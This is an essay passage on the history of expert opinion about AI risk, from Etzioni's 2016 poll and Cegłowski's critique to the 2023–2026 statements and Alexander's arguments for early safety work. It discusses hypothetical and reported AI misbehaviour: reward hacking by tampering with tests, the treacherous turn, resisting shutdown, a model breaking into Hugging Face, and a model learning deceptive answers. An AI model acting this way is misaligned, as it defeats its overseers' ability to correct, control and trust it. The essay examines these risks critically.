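Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016 under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He considered more than 25 years to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 74 of the 80 had chosen that answer or "never", he concluded that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat.

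Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether they were worried. Of the four possible answers, only "never" indicates anything about worry, because someone who thinks superintelligence will never come has no reason to fear it. Any number of the other 60 fellows, who made up three-quarters of the respondents, might have been worried.

One of the 54 was Stuart Russell. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and been counted as unconcerned. Bostrom would presumably have been counted the same way, since he had written that the dates in his own survey of experts were, if anything, too early. Bostrom's survey, unlike Etzioni's, had asked whether the effects would be good or bad. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic we should also ignore the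 catastrophic risks of climate change, which are mostly more than 25 years away too.

Etzioni could have avoided the mistake. Almost two years earlier, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of research on the risk had explained that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted work to begin anyway because they thought making such machines safe would take several decades.

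Dafoe and Russell overreached once, when they suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Expecting something in more than 25 years is not the same as thinking it inevitable, and the 75 percent are 60 of the 193 people the AAAI asked. The suggestion works as a parody of Etzioni's method, which is probably how they meant it.

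Etzioni's response, dated 2 November, was gracious but did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and repeated that his article offered "unique data on this topic". By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, it had the milder title "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which the figures also don't support.

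The poll does provide evidence about timing. Hardly any of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence before 2041, and none expected it before 2026, so Legg's early dates were unusual among his eminent colleagues. This matters to the priority claim because what is worth doing first depends on how much time is available.

### Cegłowski's outside argument

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski criticized the case for AI risk without counting how many experts supported it. In a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he granted that many believers were "freakishly smart" and could out-argue anyone. He wondered whether their arguments were right or whether very smart people were simply prone to this kind of conversion.

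Cegłowski distinguished two ways of judging a strange claim. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and tell you to prepare for a UFO that will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you examine their arguments, and after an hour you may be unable to answer them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you decline to join them.

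Cegłowski cited an earlier essay by Alexander in support. In it, Alexander described reading crackpot histories as a young man and finding each one convincing, then finding the rebuttal just as convincing. He concluded that he could not trust his own judgement of such arguments, and he called this policy of distrust "epistemic learned helplessness". Cegłowski, who said late-night radio shows about UFOs used to frighten him on the drive home, thought the policy suited AI risk very well.

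He also objected to the substance of the argument, and some of these objections deserve an answer. He doubted that intelligence was a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. He observed that the AI that worked in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and that these networks have no obvious part for a machine to improve over and over. In his best-known example, Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, despite his brilliance. That is a fair point about persuasion, but it is less reassuring about power, since people decide where most cats live and whether they breed without having to persuade them.

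In the later part of the talk, Cegłowski made the "outside argument", which is about what believing in AI risk does to people. He said that believers multiply trillions of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seems worth anyone's time. He compared this with what people heard under communism, where the promise to fix the whole world first was used to explain why everything was always broken. He said that believers also tend to accept other ideas, including nanotechnology, immortality and the settlement of the galaxy. They hope to build something with the attributes of God, feel that little time is left, need money, and give one another credit for being outlandish. He thought the powerful ones had begun to behave like the scheming machine they feared.

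Much of this could be true of the believers even if they were right about AI. Cegłowski presented the points as effects on the industry and its culture, which makes them reasons to dislike the movement or worry about its influence. They count against the idea itself only if ideas with this sort of following usually turn out to be false. That premise is reasonable, since most people who have announced the end of the world have been wrong. A listener who cannot assess the argument does well to start with low odds and ask for more than a clever chain of reasoning.

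But low odds are only a starting point, as the opening of Cegłowski's own talk shows. In 1945, the physicists at Los Alamos asked whether their test bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They were very clever people in a remote compound with a theory about the end of the world, yet he called their question "a legitimate concern". They settled it by calculation, which meant taking the inside view. Cegłowski argued that nuclear reactions obey simple laws that the physicists understood fairly well, while our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. He may be right, but this is also an inside-view argument, and if we understand the mind that poorly, it is as hard to justify confidence that AI is safe as confidence that it is dangerous.

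The comparison to people in robes also fits some believers better than others. The warnings Alexander quoted from Russell do not mention immortality or the galaxy. If the objection to an idea is about who believes it, naming more credible believers is a fair reply. Alexander's 2015 list is more useful for that than it was for rebutting a claim about the whole field.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treated the outside view as only a secondary concern of Cegłowski's. His main worry, as MIRI read him, was that there are many ways to misuse AI in the near term, and that fear of a distant catastrophe might distract people from them. The end of his talk supports this reading, because there he turned to surveillance and the use of machine learning to exploit people. This is an objection to the priority claim, and it would stand even if every expert were worried. Critics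 were still making it years later, when Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

### The statements of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The existence claim is no longer in dispute, mainly because of the extinction statement of May 2023. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio, and Eric Horvitz, whom the press had often presented in 2015 as a voice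 of calm. Andrew Barto, who wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, also signed. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on a web forum, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta", where LeCun worked.

The signatories called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is also a claim about priority, but a weaker one than Alexander's. Someone can rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war without thinking that any particular researcher should drop other work for it. The statement also does not show how common the signatories' view is, because nobody knows how many people saw the sentence and decided not to sign.

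The statement of October 2025 has many more signatories but is weaker as expert testimony. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* eventually listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by another campaign. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted five Nobel laureates, including Hinton, and dozens of professors. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon. The preamble mentions lost jobs, lost liberty and national security as well as extinction, so a signatory may have been concerned about any of these.

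The 2025 statement uses expert opinion in a new way. In 2015, critics wanted to hear that real experts were worried before they would take the risk seriously, so a divided field was a reason to carry on. The statement's signatories want to hear that experts are reassured before anyone goes ahead, which makes a divided field a reason to stop.

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building the most advanced models. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200. Many of these signatories would meet Sofge's definition of genuine AI researchers as "people who grapple with making systems that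 work at all".

They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development in case they were needed, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and listed the better-known signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and, this time, Meta's chief scientist.

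The letter followed the discovery that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cegłowski had called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because no one could study it experimentally with the technology of 2016, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) had quoted the phrase with approval the month before. The break-in means that people can now investigate how an AI system escapes control, rather than relying only on thought experiments, though a break-in by one model is not evidence that superintelligence is near.

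Mowshowitz quoted a count by Andrew Trask that, unusually, gives the signatures as a share of each company's staff. Trask divided the signatures he found on the first evening by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google and DeepMind together, and 4% for all of them combined.

The quarrel of 2015 lacked figures for how common the worry was, and these percentages don't supply them. The staff totals cover everyone with a LinkedIn profile at the company, whatever their job, and the letter had been public for less than a day. Some people who shared the worry may not have wanted to say so at work. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that evening, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Others who signed may not fear extinction. Mowshowitz says that many of the employees are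 "terrified", but he also praises the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling" for that same reason. The true share of employees who fear a catastrophe could therefore be well above 4%, or below it.

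## The claim that sceptics and believers agreed, and the case for starting early

After giving his twelve names, Alexander worried that readers who compared his list with Naam's might wrongly conclude that AI researchers had split into two camps, each calling the other mad. He used the second half of the post to argue that there was hardly any controversy. A week later he published a separate argument for starting safety work at once. The two arguments are connected because he rejected any attempt to stop AI research in the first, which left starting sooner as the only way to gain time for safety work.

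### The case that there was no controversy

Alexander found that the sceptics kept making the same two points, that nobody was near human-level AI or could see a path to it, and that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was "an idiot". He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. In his summary, sceptics and believers both thought that a couple of bright people should probably start on preliminary aspects of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban research.

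Alexander's best evidence came from two men whom journalists often quoted as sceptics. LeCun had dismissed the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, people still needed to think about it, "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". LeCun's model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was common. He added, citing Bengio, that there was "quite a bit of time".

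Horvitz had told American public radio that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he would not call the singularity ridiculous, and said he had "mixed feelings". He and other AI scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself. He thought the stakes justified the effort even if such scenarios were unlikely. Alexander thought these views made Horvitz more of an ally than an opponent.

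Alexander also denied that believers expected AI sooner than sceptics did. The researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey on average gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected it significantly later. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had collected dated predictions in a table, and Alexander saw no general tendency for believers to give earlier dates. Armstrong, who worked on goal alignment himself, gave the latest date in the table.

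This evidence shows that people can worry about AI without expecting it soon, but not that believers in general thought it was far off. The first half of the same post suggests that many did not. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and Alexander counted belief in a near-term singularity as one way to qualify for his list.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

Alexander partly acknowledged that the agreement was incomplete. He wrote that the two sides differed over "when we should start preparing", but then that both wanted a few people to start. He later conceded "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. He thought these depended mostly on whether someone expected a fast takeoff.

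That difference affects whether "a couple of bright people" are enough. If AI improves slowly, a few people can study the problem until faults appear in working systems, and then the field can grow. But if it improves in days, nearly all the work has to be done beforehand, which would take far more than a couple of people. A sceptic could therefore consider the couple sufficient while a believer considered them a beginning. Paul Torek, one of the first commenters, noticed this. He wanted more than a few smart people on the problem, and told the others to call him "an AI risk fanatic".

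By that summer the sceptics arguably had what they were asking for. Besides MIRI and Musk's gift, GiveWell counted the Future of Humanity Institute, which was about as small as MIRI, and a couple of newer organisations. A sceptic who accepted Alexander's summary could have said that this was plenty, but Alexander's own view implied that more was needed. A week later he wrote that AI risk was as important as curing diseases, detecting asteroids and saving the environment, and a couple of bright people would not be enough for medicine.

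The two sides also had different work in mind. LeCun wanted ethics panels and guidelines, while MIRI wanted mathematical research on the goals of machines. Horvitz's off switch was closer to MIRI's concerns, and it is the best evidence of common ground. Some sceptics did not fit the summary. Ng saw nothing productive to do yet, and Littman had dismissed the fear. Littman's department at Brown repeated his remark on its blog six days after Alexander's post, in Polhemus's *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (2015).

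The summary was still good publicity. When Krakovna reposted it for the Future of Life Institute, she shortened it further, saying that AI researchers agree that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Hardly anyone favours hype or opposes a little research. A professor could agree with that without believing that AI might kill anyone or changing his own work. Alexander had been defending people who feared human extinction, but his request was so modest that refusing it looked unreasonable.

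Sixteen months later, Etzioni published his poll, and Dafoe and Russell accused him of complaining about Bostrom's book without addressing what they saw as the reason for its influence, the clarity of its explanation. The sharpness of their reply suggests that the two sides still disagreed about something important. Bayesian Investor's *Why Don’t AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) pointed out that the researchers in a later survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance and were still divided over whether the problem was important to work on. Alexander, discussing the same survey on Slate Star Codex, could not tell to what extent they expected a fast takeoff.

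A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that Alexander started after Slate Star Codex, later attributed the disagreement to different starting assumptions. Until someone proves otherwise, one side assumes advanced AI is friendly or containable and the other assumes it is dangerous. The same uncertainty therefore reassures one side and alarms the other, though both could have agreed with Alexander's 2015 summary.

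### What he gave up by ruling out bans

Alexander had practical reasons to reject bans. A ban had no realistic chance in 2015, and he needed the goodwill of AI researchers, who had reason to fear alarm about AI. He cited a Slate article that quoted LeCun's 2013 complaint: "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades." Researchers had seen their budgets cut when AI failed to live up to science fiction, and a campaign to prohibit their work would have confirmed their fears.

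But a demand can be hopeless without being idiotic. If AI will eventually destroy humanity unless someone solves goal alignment, slowing it down is an obvious remedy to consider, yet Alexander dismissed the strongest version of it with an insult. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* later set out the reasons people usually give for not trying. One is that convincing AI professors, let alone a large part of humanity, would be practically impossible. Another is that people who never build powerful AI will die when the sun swallows the Earth, which is an argument against a permanent ban but not against a twenty-year delay.

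A third reason on the list is hard to reconcile with Alexander's case for starting early. Safety work may be best done just before anyone builds a dangerous system. If work done long in advance is nearly useless, a delay gains little, and so does an early start. Anyone who argues, as Alexander did, that early work is valuable has to accept that extra years would be too.

By 2023 some of the most respected people in the field were asking for those years. Russell signed that year's open letter calling for a pause, as did Bengio, whose "quite a bit of time" LeCun had cited. Such a pause is much narrower than a ban on AI research, but the 2025 statement did call for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which had reposted Alexander's line about idiots, advertised the statement in a banner across its website, even above old posts such as *What to think about machines that think*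 (Bensinger, 2015).

Horvitz and LeCun, whom Alexander had cited as evidence of agreement, later diverged. Horvitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. LeCun later put the risk at effectively zero, which is not far from the "very unlikely" of 2015 but leaves little reason to design precautions. The agreement Alexander described was real, but it held only while the danger seemed remote and the request was small.

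Nobody could have obtained a ban in 2015, so the main thing he gave up was thinking about how to slow AI if that became necessary. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for tools that could slow development. A couple of bright people could have begun that work eleven years earlier.

### The five premises

"No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work" appeared on 29 May 2015. A commenter on the list had challenged Alexander to give the short version of the case for taking AI risk seriously, and he repeated his answer at the top of the new post on Slate Star Codex:

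1. If humanity doesn't blow itself up, we will eventually create human-level AI.
2. If we create human-level AI, technological progress will continue and will eventually reach AI far above the human level.
3. If AI far above the human level comes into existence, it will eventually overpower humanity so completely that our existence will depend on its goals being aligned with ours.
4. Useful research is possible now that will improve our chances of getting goal alignment right.
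5. Given that we can start now, we probably should, since leaving the research until there is a clear and present need for it is unwise.

He was more than 95% confident in each of the first three premises, which he regarded as claims only that trends will reach their end points if nothing stops them. He gave the last two around 50% each. If he meant each figure to assume that the earlier premises are true, the chance that all five hold is between about 21% and 25%. That would be more than enough to justify an inexpensive project with human survival at stake, and it is far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But premise 4 includes no estimate of how much early research would improve our chances. If the improvement is minute, the case again depends on multiplying a very small number by a very large one.

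Within hours of Alexander reporting that nobody had seriously challenged the first three premises, several readers attacked the third. A commenter called DrBeat thought that success depends mostly on luck, which no machine can work out by thinking. Another, a former military officer with excellent test scores, said that he had been an awesome tactician but that his soldiers and superiors had all hated him. Alexander answered that Caesar, Napoleon and Hitler had taken over governments, and asked whether an AI would necessarily be dumber than Caesar. The officer's side replied that Caesar had a family name and an army. Intelligence helps in acquiring both, but Alexander's 95% looks high for a premise that depends on so many unstated steps.

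The other weakness is the word "eventually". In *SSC Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about the post, one reader argued that someone who gives AI less than a 1% chance of arriving before the year 3000 could accept the first premise and sensibly do nothing. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a safety researcher acknowledged that his own first argument had the same gap. If AI is 500 years away and some other world-changing technology is due in 20, he said, nobody should be working on AI safety now. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much this mattered. One thought most of the debate was about when AI would arrive, while another had found that doubters usually don't believe an AI would want to hurt anyone.

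### Whether anyone could do useful work in 2015

Most of the commenters who resisted Alexander accepted the danger but thought it was too early to do anything about it. They argued that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them. Safety research done in 2015, they thought, might look just as silly to the people who eventually build superintelligent machines.

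Alexander first pointed out that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times more for a single fight than anyone had ever spent on AI risk. That shows the world can spare the money, but not that the money would achieve anything. His more serious reply was that the task in 2015 was to work out what kinds of problem there would be, not to write a conscience for a machine built in 2075. He considered this work philosophy, which can start before the engineering. He gave three examples.

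The first is wireheading. People with electrodes in certain regions of the brain will press a button to stimulate those regions thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns from rewards might do something similar. If it were told to cure cancer, it could reprogram the part of itself that records how much cancer it has cured, set the record to the largest number its memory can hold, and then look for more memory. Alexander remembered hearing of a program that had hacked its own measure of success but couldn't find the source. A commenter identified it as Eurisko, an early AI program that improved its own rules of thumb. One of those rules had begun crediting itself, after the fact, with everything that worked.

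The second problem comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In Pascal's Wager, a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. Most people reject this argument without being able to say what is wrong with it. A machine that multiplies probabilities by rewards might obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, even if the threat was very unlikely to be carried out.

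Alexander called the third problem the evil genie effect, which Bostrom's Riemann machine also illustrates. A machine ordered to bring peace might kill everyone, because that is the fastest and surest way to do it. He added that people often don't know exactly what they mean.

Alexander drew questions from each of these that researchers could take up immediately. He asked why humans resist Pascal's Wager and whether a formula could capture the way they do it. He also asked how a person can understand wireheading and feel no urge to try it. He compared starting early with space travel, where people who reach nearly the speed of light in 2100 and for some reason must exceed it by 2120 will be glad that somebody discovered relativity early.

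The comparison with relativity assumes what he needed to prove, since relativity was a tested theory and the study of superintelligence had nothing to test. One reader thought an AI turning civilisation into memory chips to store a higher score sounded a lot like Turing's locked box. Others argued that such a machine would be as harmless as most addicts, because anything able to rewrite its own score could more easily rewrite the part of itself that cares about the score, and would find that shortcut long before it learned to conquer the world. The best reply was that the machine might still want to protect its pleasant condition for as long as possible.

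A commenter who knew the field made a more damaging criticism. He said that MIRI had produced one interesting mathematical result with practically no bearing on safety, while ordinary AI researchers already spent a lot of time making sure that rewards produced the behaviour they wanted. Another reader objected that the only alternative was to wait until someone had built a dangerous system, and a third proposed working on the safety of real systems as people developed them.

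The strongest defence of theory also came from the comments, where one reader argued that if we can't describe a safe superintelligence even with unlimited computing power, we can hardly be confident in a practical one. As an exercise, he proposed writing down a goal that would make a superintelligent computer flip a switch, turn itself off and do nothing else. People can try this without a working superintelligence, and they learn something if they fail.

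### Why not leave it to later researchers

Alexander gave three reasons against waiting, in response to the reasonable objection to premise 5 that the work should be left to people in 2040, who will know far more about AI than anyone did in 2015.

Alexander took the first from Bostrom, who called it the treacherous turn. As long as people can switch it off, a machine with the goal of curing cancer will do best by developing medicines, which people will support. Once nobody can stop it, killing all the patients may be quicker. The machine would therefore pass every test people gave it while they could still switch it off. Alexander compared this with evolution, in which animals never developed a defence against heroin because for hundreds of millions of years none of them was intelligent enough to make it.

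If that is right, experiments on weaker machines are not enough. But theory developed without any machines is even more open to this objection, because nothing corrects it at any stage. The treacherous turn is a good reason to do theory as well as experiments, but it gives little reason to expect theory to succeed before the experiments are done.

The second reason was that a fast takeoff would leave no time to study the first human-level machines. The third was that even without a fast takeoff, there might be too little time. The survey's average date of 2040 gave researchers 25 years, and people had already spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager without finding a general solution. To show that problems take longer than people expect, Alexander also recalled the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the founders of AI allowed two months for teaching computers to understand language. But if researchers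 habitually underestimate how long AI problems take, human-level machines will also come later than 2040 and leave more time for safety work.

His conclusion was milder than some of his argument. He did not want all of civilisation's resources devoted to the subject. He also repeated the view of some people in the field that money was no longer the main shortage after Musk's gift, and that the field lacked, if anything, able people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI.

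### Tools and off switches

Two objections, if sound, would have made most of this research unnecessary. One was that people could build a tool instead of an agent. DrBeat proposed an "oracle" in a box, which answers questions, cannot act, and records its thinking for people to read. People could then ask it how to build a safe AI. The usual reply was that if you can trust the oracle's answers, you have already solved goal alignment, and if you can't, you are relying on the box to contain it. Readers added that a machine whose goal is to answer well has a motive to acquire more computers, and that human programmers can hide malicious code in plain sight.

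A commenter called Adam, who knew how people write such programs, was unimpressed by the story about the greedy oracle. He said you ask for an answer that is 99% certain, or the best one available after three days on 32 assigned processors, rather than a perfect one. That is a good answer to the story, but it doesn't address a more mundane worry that another reader raised in passing, which was how long it would be before somebody let the oracle out because it had been safe so far and this would make everything faster. Companies have since given their models access to the internet and to other people's computers for much the same reason.

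The other objection, from a reader called stillnotking, was that a machine would stop if someone told it to in time. Alexander replied that a machine ordered to make peace would foresee this and keep people from finding out anything that might make them stop it. Another commenter retorted that people don't build cars without brakes, and that obeying an order to stop would be the machine's highest priority.

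Making shutdown the machine's highest priority causes a new problem, as a reader called Kaj explained. The machine then has a reason to provoke people into pressing the button, but if it values its task more, it has a reason to stop them from pressing it. Kaj quoted a recent paper's definition of a "corrigible" machine as one that tolerates correction, doesn't manipulate its programmers, repairs its own safety measures, and builds only successors that do the same. Horvitz had raised the same question on the radio. This example supports premise 4 better than any of Alexander's three, because it was a real problem that people could state exactly in 2015 and that the reader who trusted in brakes had not noticed.

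### How the topics have fared

Alexander predicted that future AIs would use either reinforcement learning or formal mathematical decision-making, and said he would be extremely surprised if they used neither. Developers use reinforcement learning to train today's language models, but don't build the models around an explicit calculation of probabilities and rewards. So Pascal's Wager has mattered least of his three problems.

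The concern about wireheading has held up best, though in a milder form. Models trained for reward regularly exploit flaws in how their work is scored, for instance by tampering with the tests that code is supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is much more like Eurisko's rule that took credit for everything than like a machine that destroys civilisation to get more memory. Early theorists were right about where problems would arise, but developers have had to look for remedies by experimenting on actual models, as the third commenter had recommended.

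The evil genie, a machine that follows the letter of an English sentence but misses its spirit, is a mixed case. One reader objected in 2015 that such a machine was "a tiny, tiny corner" of what was possible, and that one that followed the intent might be easier to build. He expected AI to come from vast statistical networks in which the goal isn't written in any one place, and thought building it would be more like gardening than programming. He was largely right, since language models usually interpret people's meaning correctly. Alexander had written that the desire to do what we mean would have to be built in "from the ground up", and another reader had asked why a machine couldn't first learn what people mean and then adopt it as a goal. Developers now work in roughly that order, training a model on text and then training it to be helpful.

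It remains an open question whether the second stage changes a model's goals or only its outward behaviour. In a discussion of proposals for a pause, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined a machine that people punish for reporting that a compound will poison all humans. It might learn to describe the compound as tasty calorie-free chocolate instead, with no intention to deceive, because people approve of that kind of answer. Another commenter there said the whole point of a pause was to allow enough time to work on such problems, which had been Alexander's reason for starting in 2015.

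## The arguments of the Superintelligence FAQ

Alexander (2016) wrote *Superintelligence FAQ* for people who had never thought about AI risk, whereas his 2015 posts were for people who already had opinions about it. He published it on LessWrong on 20 September, the day Etzioni's poll appeared, and described the explanations as "loosely adapted" from Bostrom's book. The headings are questions a doubtful reader might ask, and most of the answers lead to the next question. The FAQ was also one of the essays he tested on readers that autumn.

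In the first answer, Alexander defined superintelligence in two sentences, then imagined a reader who finds it "a lot like science fiction" and replied mainly by citing Legg, Hawking, Gates, Musk and Russell. This repeats the existence claim at the point where a newcomer decides whether to read on. He was careless with some details, placing Andrew Ng at Facebook instead of Baidu and crediting Legg's phrase about "absolute power" to interviews, though it comes from Legg's dissertation.

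The rest of the FAQ argues that AI might go from human level to far above it too quickly for people to react, and that a machine that far above us could overpower us. It would have a reason to do so if its makers gave it a simple goal that left out the many other things people care about. The obvious precautions would fail, so researchers need to work out how to give a machine the right goals before anybody builds it. The danger would remain even if AI took fifty years to surpass us, since it could still have bad goals. But Alexander conceded that a slow takeoff would make planning now as silly as Ng said it was, so the case for making it a priority now depends on a fast takeoff.

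### How quickly AI might pass the human range

Alexander admitted in 2016 that no AI could "pass a first-grade reading comprehension test", but argued that this was no reason to put off worrying about machines that were still dumber than rats. His description of AI's abilities has dated worse than anything else in the FAQ. An editor later added a note that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, outscored 89% of people on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam, the American tests for college, law school and legal practice. Another note, at the top, warns that the FAQ is several years out of date. In *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, Alexander wrote that AI was in a sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, and that its remaining faults were confusion, hallucination and poor performance as an independent agent. He was right that AI's weakness in 2016 did not guarantee safety,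 but the seven years it took to go from failing a first-grade test to passing the bar exam were a period of rapid, ordinary progress rather than a fast takeoff.

Alexander also described a slow takeoff, which lasts decades, and a moderate one, in which AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 but far smarter than Einstein in 2066. To show what the difference depends on, he imagined computers that match rats in 2020 and gain two points a year on an invented scale of intelligence. He then measured the same computers on a second scale, which he thought fit evolution and neuroscience better.

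| Level | First scale | Alexander's year | Correct year | Second scale | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as he is above the idiot | 340 | 2190 | 2185 | 110 | 2060 |

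On the first scale, every date from the chimp onwards is five years too late. Going from 10 points to Einstein's 200 at two points a year takes 95 years, so the date for Einstein should be 2115. The dates on the second scale are right. The errors don't affect the example's point, which concerns the time between the average person and Einstein. That is fifty years on the first scale and one year on the second.

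The example shows only that the spacing matters, and Alexander still had to show that the second spacing was correct. He argued that evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like creatures to chimps, but only five million to get from chimps to people, and that producing an Einstein took no further evolution. His scale doesn't match these figures. If fifty million years correspond to 30 points, five million correspond to three, and computers would go from chimp to average human in eighteen months. Hardly anyone would accept that forecast. The problem is that the time evolution needed for a change may be very weak evidence of how much work engineers will need.

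His other evidence was the history of Go. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As of September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But a program can improve for years without beating a professional, and people who look only at famous victories will miss that progress. Twenty months before the FAQ appeared, *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov.

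Alexander changed his mind within a year. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) he quoted the FAQ's passage on Go and called Grace's contrary evidence "overall very convincing". Go programs, too, had improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. Grace suggested that people differ in ability partly because every generation acquires new harmful mutations. Breaking a random piece of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a piece would make it better. The small biological difference between an average person and Einstein may therefore be no guide to how hard that difference is to engineer.

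Alexander then tried a new scale, on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. This is nearly the same as the FAQ's first scale, which he had accused of "loading the dice". He still worried that if evolution raised intelligence so much between chimps and people in so short a time, general intelligence may be easy to increase once it exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

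One reader of the FAQ complained that "superintelligence" is meaningless until someone defines intelligence, and asked whether a committee, a virus or an alien civilisation might qualify. The argument still works, because anyone can restate it in terms of what a machine can do. Alexander did this in his 2026 definitions when, for instance, he defined superhuman AI as AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. But the complaint is valid against the scales, because "two points a year" means nothing without a way to measure a point. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* examines the claim, which it traces to Yudkowsky, that people occupy a narrow band of ability. It uses no formal unit, and instead compares the range among people with other distances, such as the one from a mouse to a human.

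In the 2026 post, Alexander estimated how long it would take to go from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to superhuman AI. He gave a 25% chance that it would take less than a year, 50% for less than four years and 75% for less than ten. A takeoff of days or weeks would account for only part of the first 25%. His median estimate of four years is much closer to the FAQ's moderate takeoff than to its slow one, so he dropped the argument from Einstein but kept most of its conclusion.

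### Faster hardware and self-improvement

Alexander had two further reasons to expect a fast takeoff. One was that somebody could move a human-level AI to a better computer. AlphaGo had used about half a petaflop of computing power, and TaihuLight, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer, had almost 100 petaflops, about 200 times as much. On TaihuLight the AI might become more intelligent, or it might have the same thoughts 200 times faster. At that speed, an artificial Einstein that had been having one revolutionary idea every five years would have one about every nine days.

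Alexander said that whether the AI would become more intelligent depends on how much intelligence improves with computing power. His evidence was that bigger brains go with greater intelligence, both across species and among people. He also thought the "few hundred thousand years since australopithecines" had been too short for evolution to devise complicated new algorithms. But the australopithecines died out roughly two million years ago, so evolution had several times as long. Grace thought the argument from brain size did not work in any straightforward way.

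AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* contains a more careful version of the argument. If small differences in brain size cause the large differences in people's ability to devise new theories of physics, then the much larger differences possible with computers might have very large effects. Most of the doubt is about whether brain size is the cause, because the evidence is a correlation. More computing power also helps much less with some problems than with others. On a problem of the kind Selman described, where each added variable doubles the work, a computer 200 times faster can handle only seven or eight more variables.

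Thinking faster without becoming more intelligent would also help less than it seems, because a physicist who thinks 200 times faster still has to wait for experiments. By 2026 Alexander was making this point against his own argument, writing that technology advances through tinkering and that many people may have to work with one generation of it before anyone has the ideas for the next.

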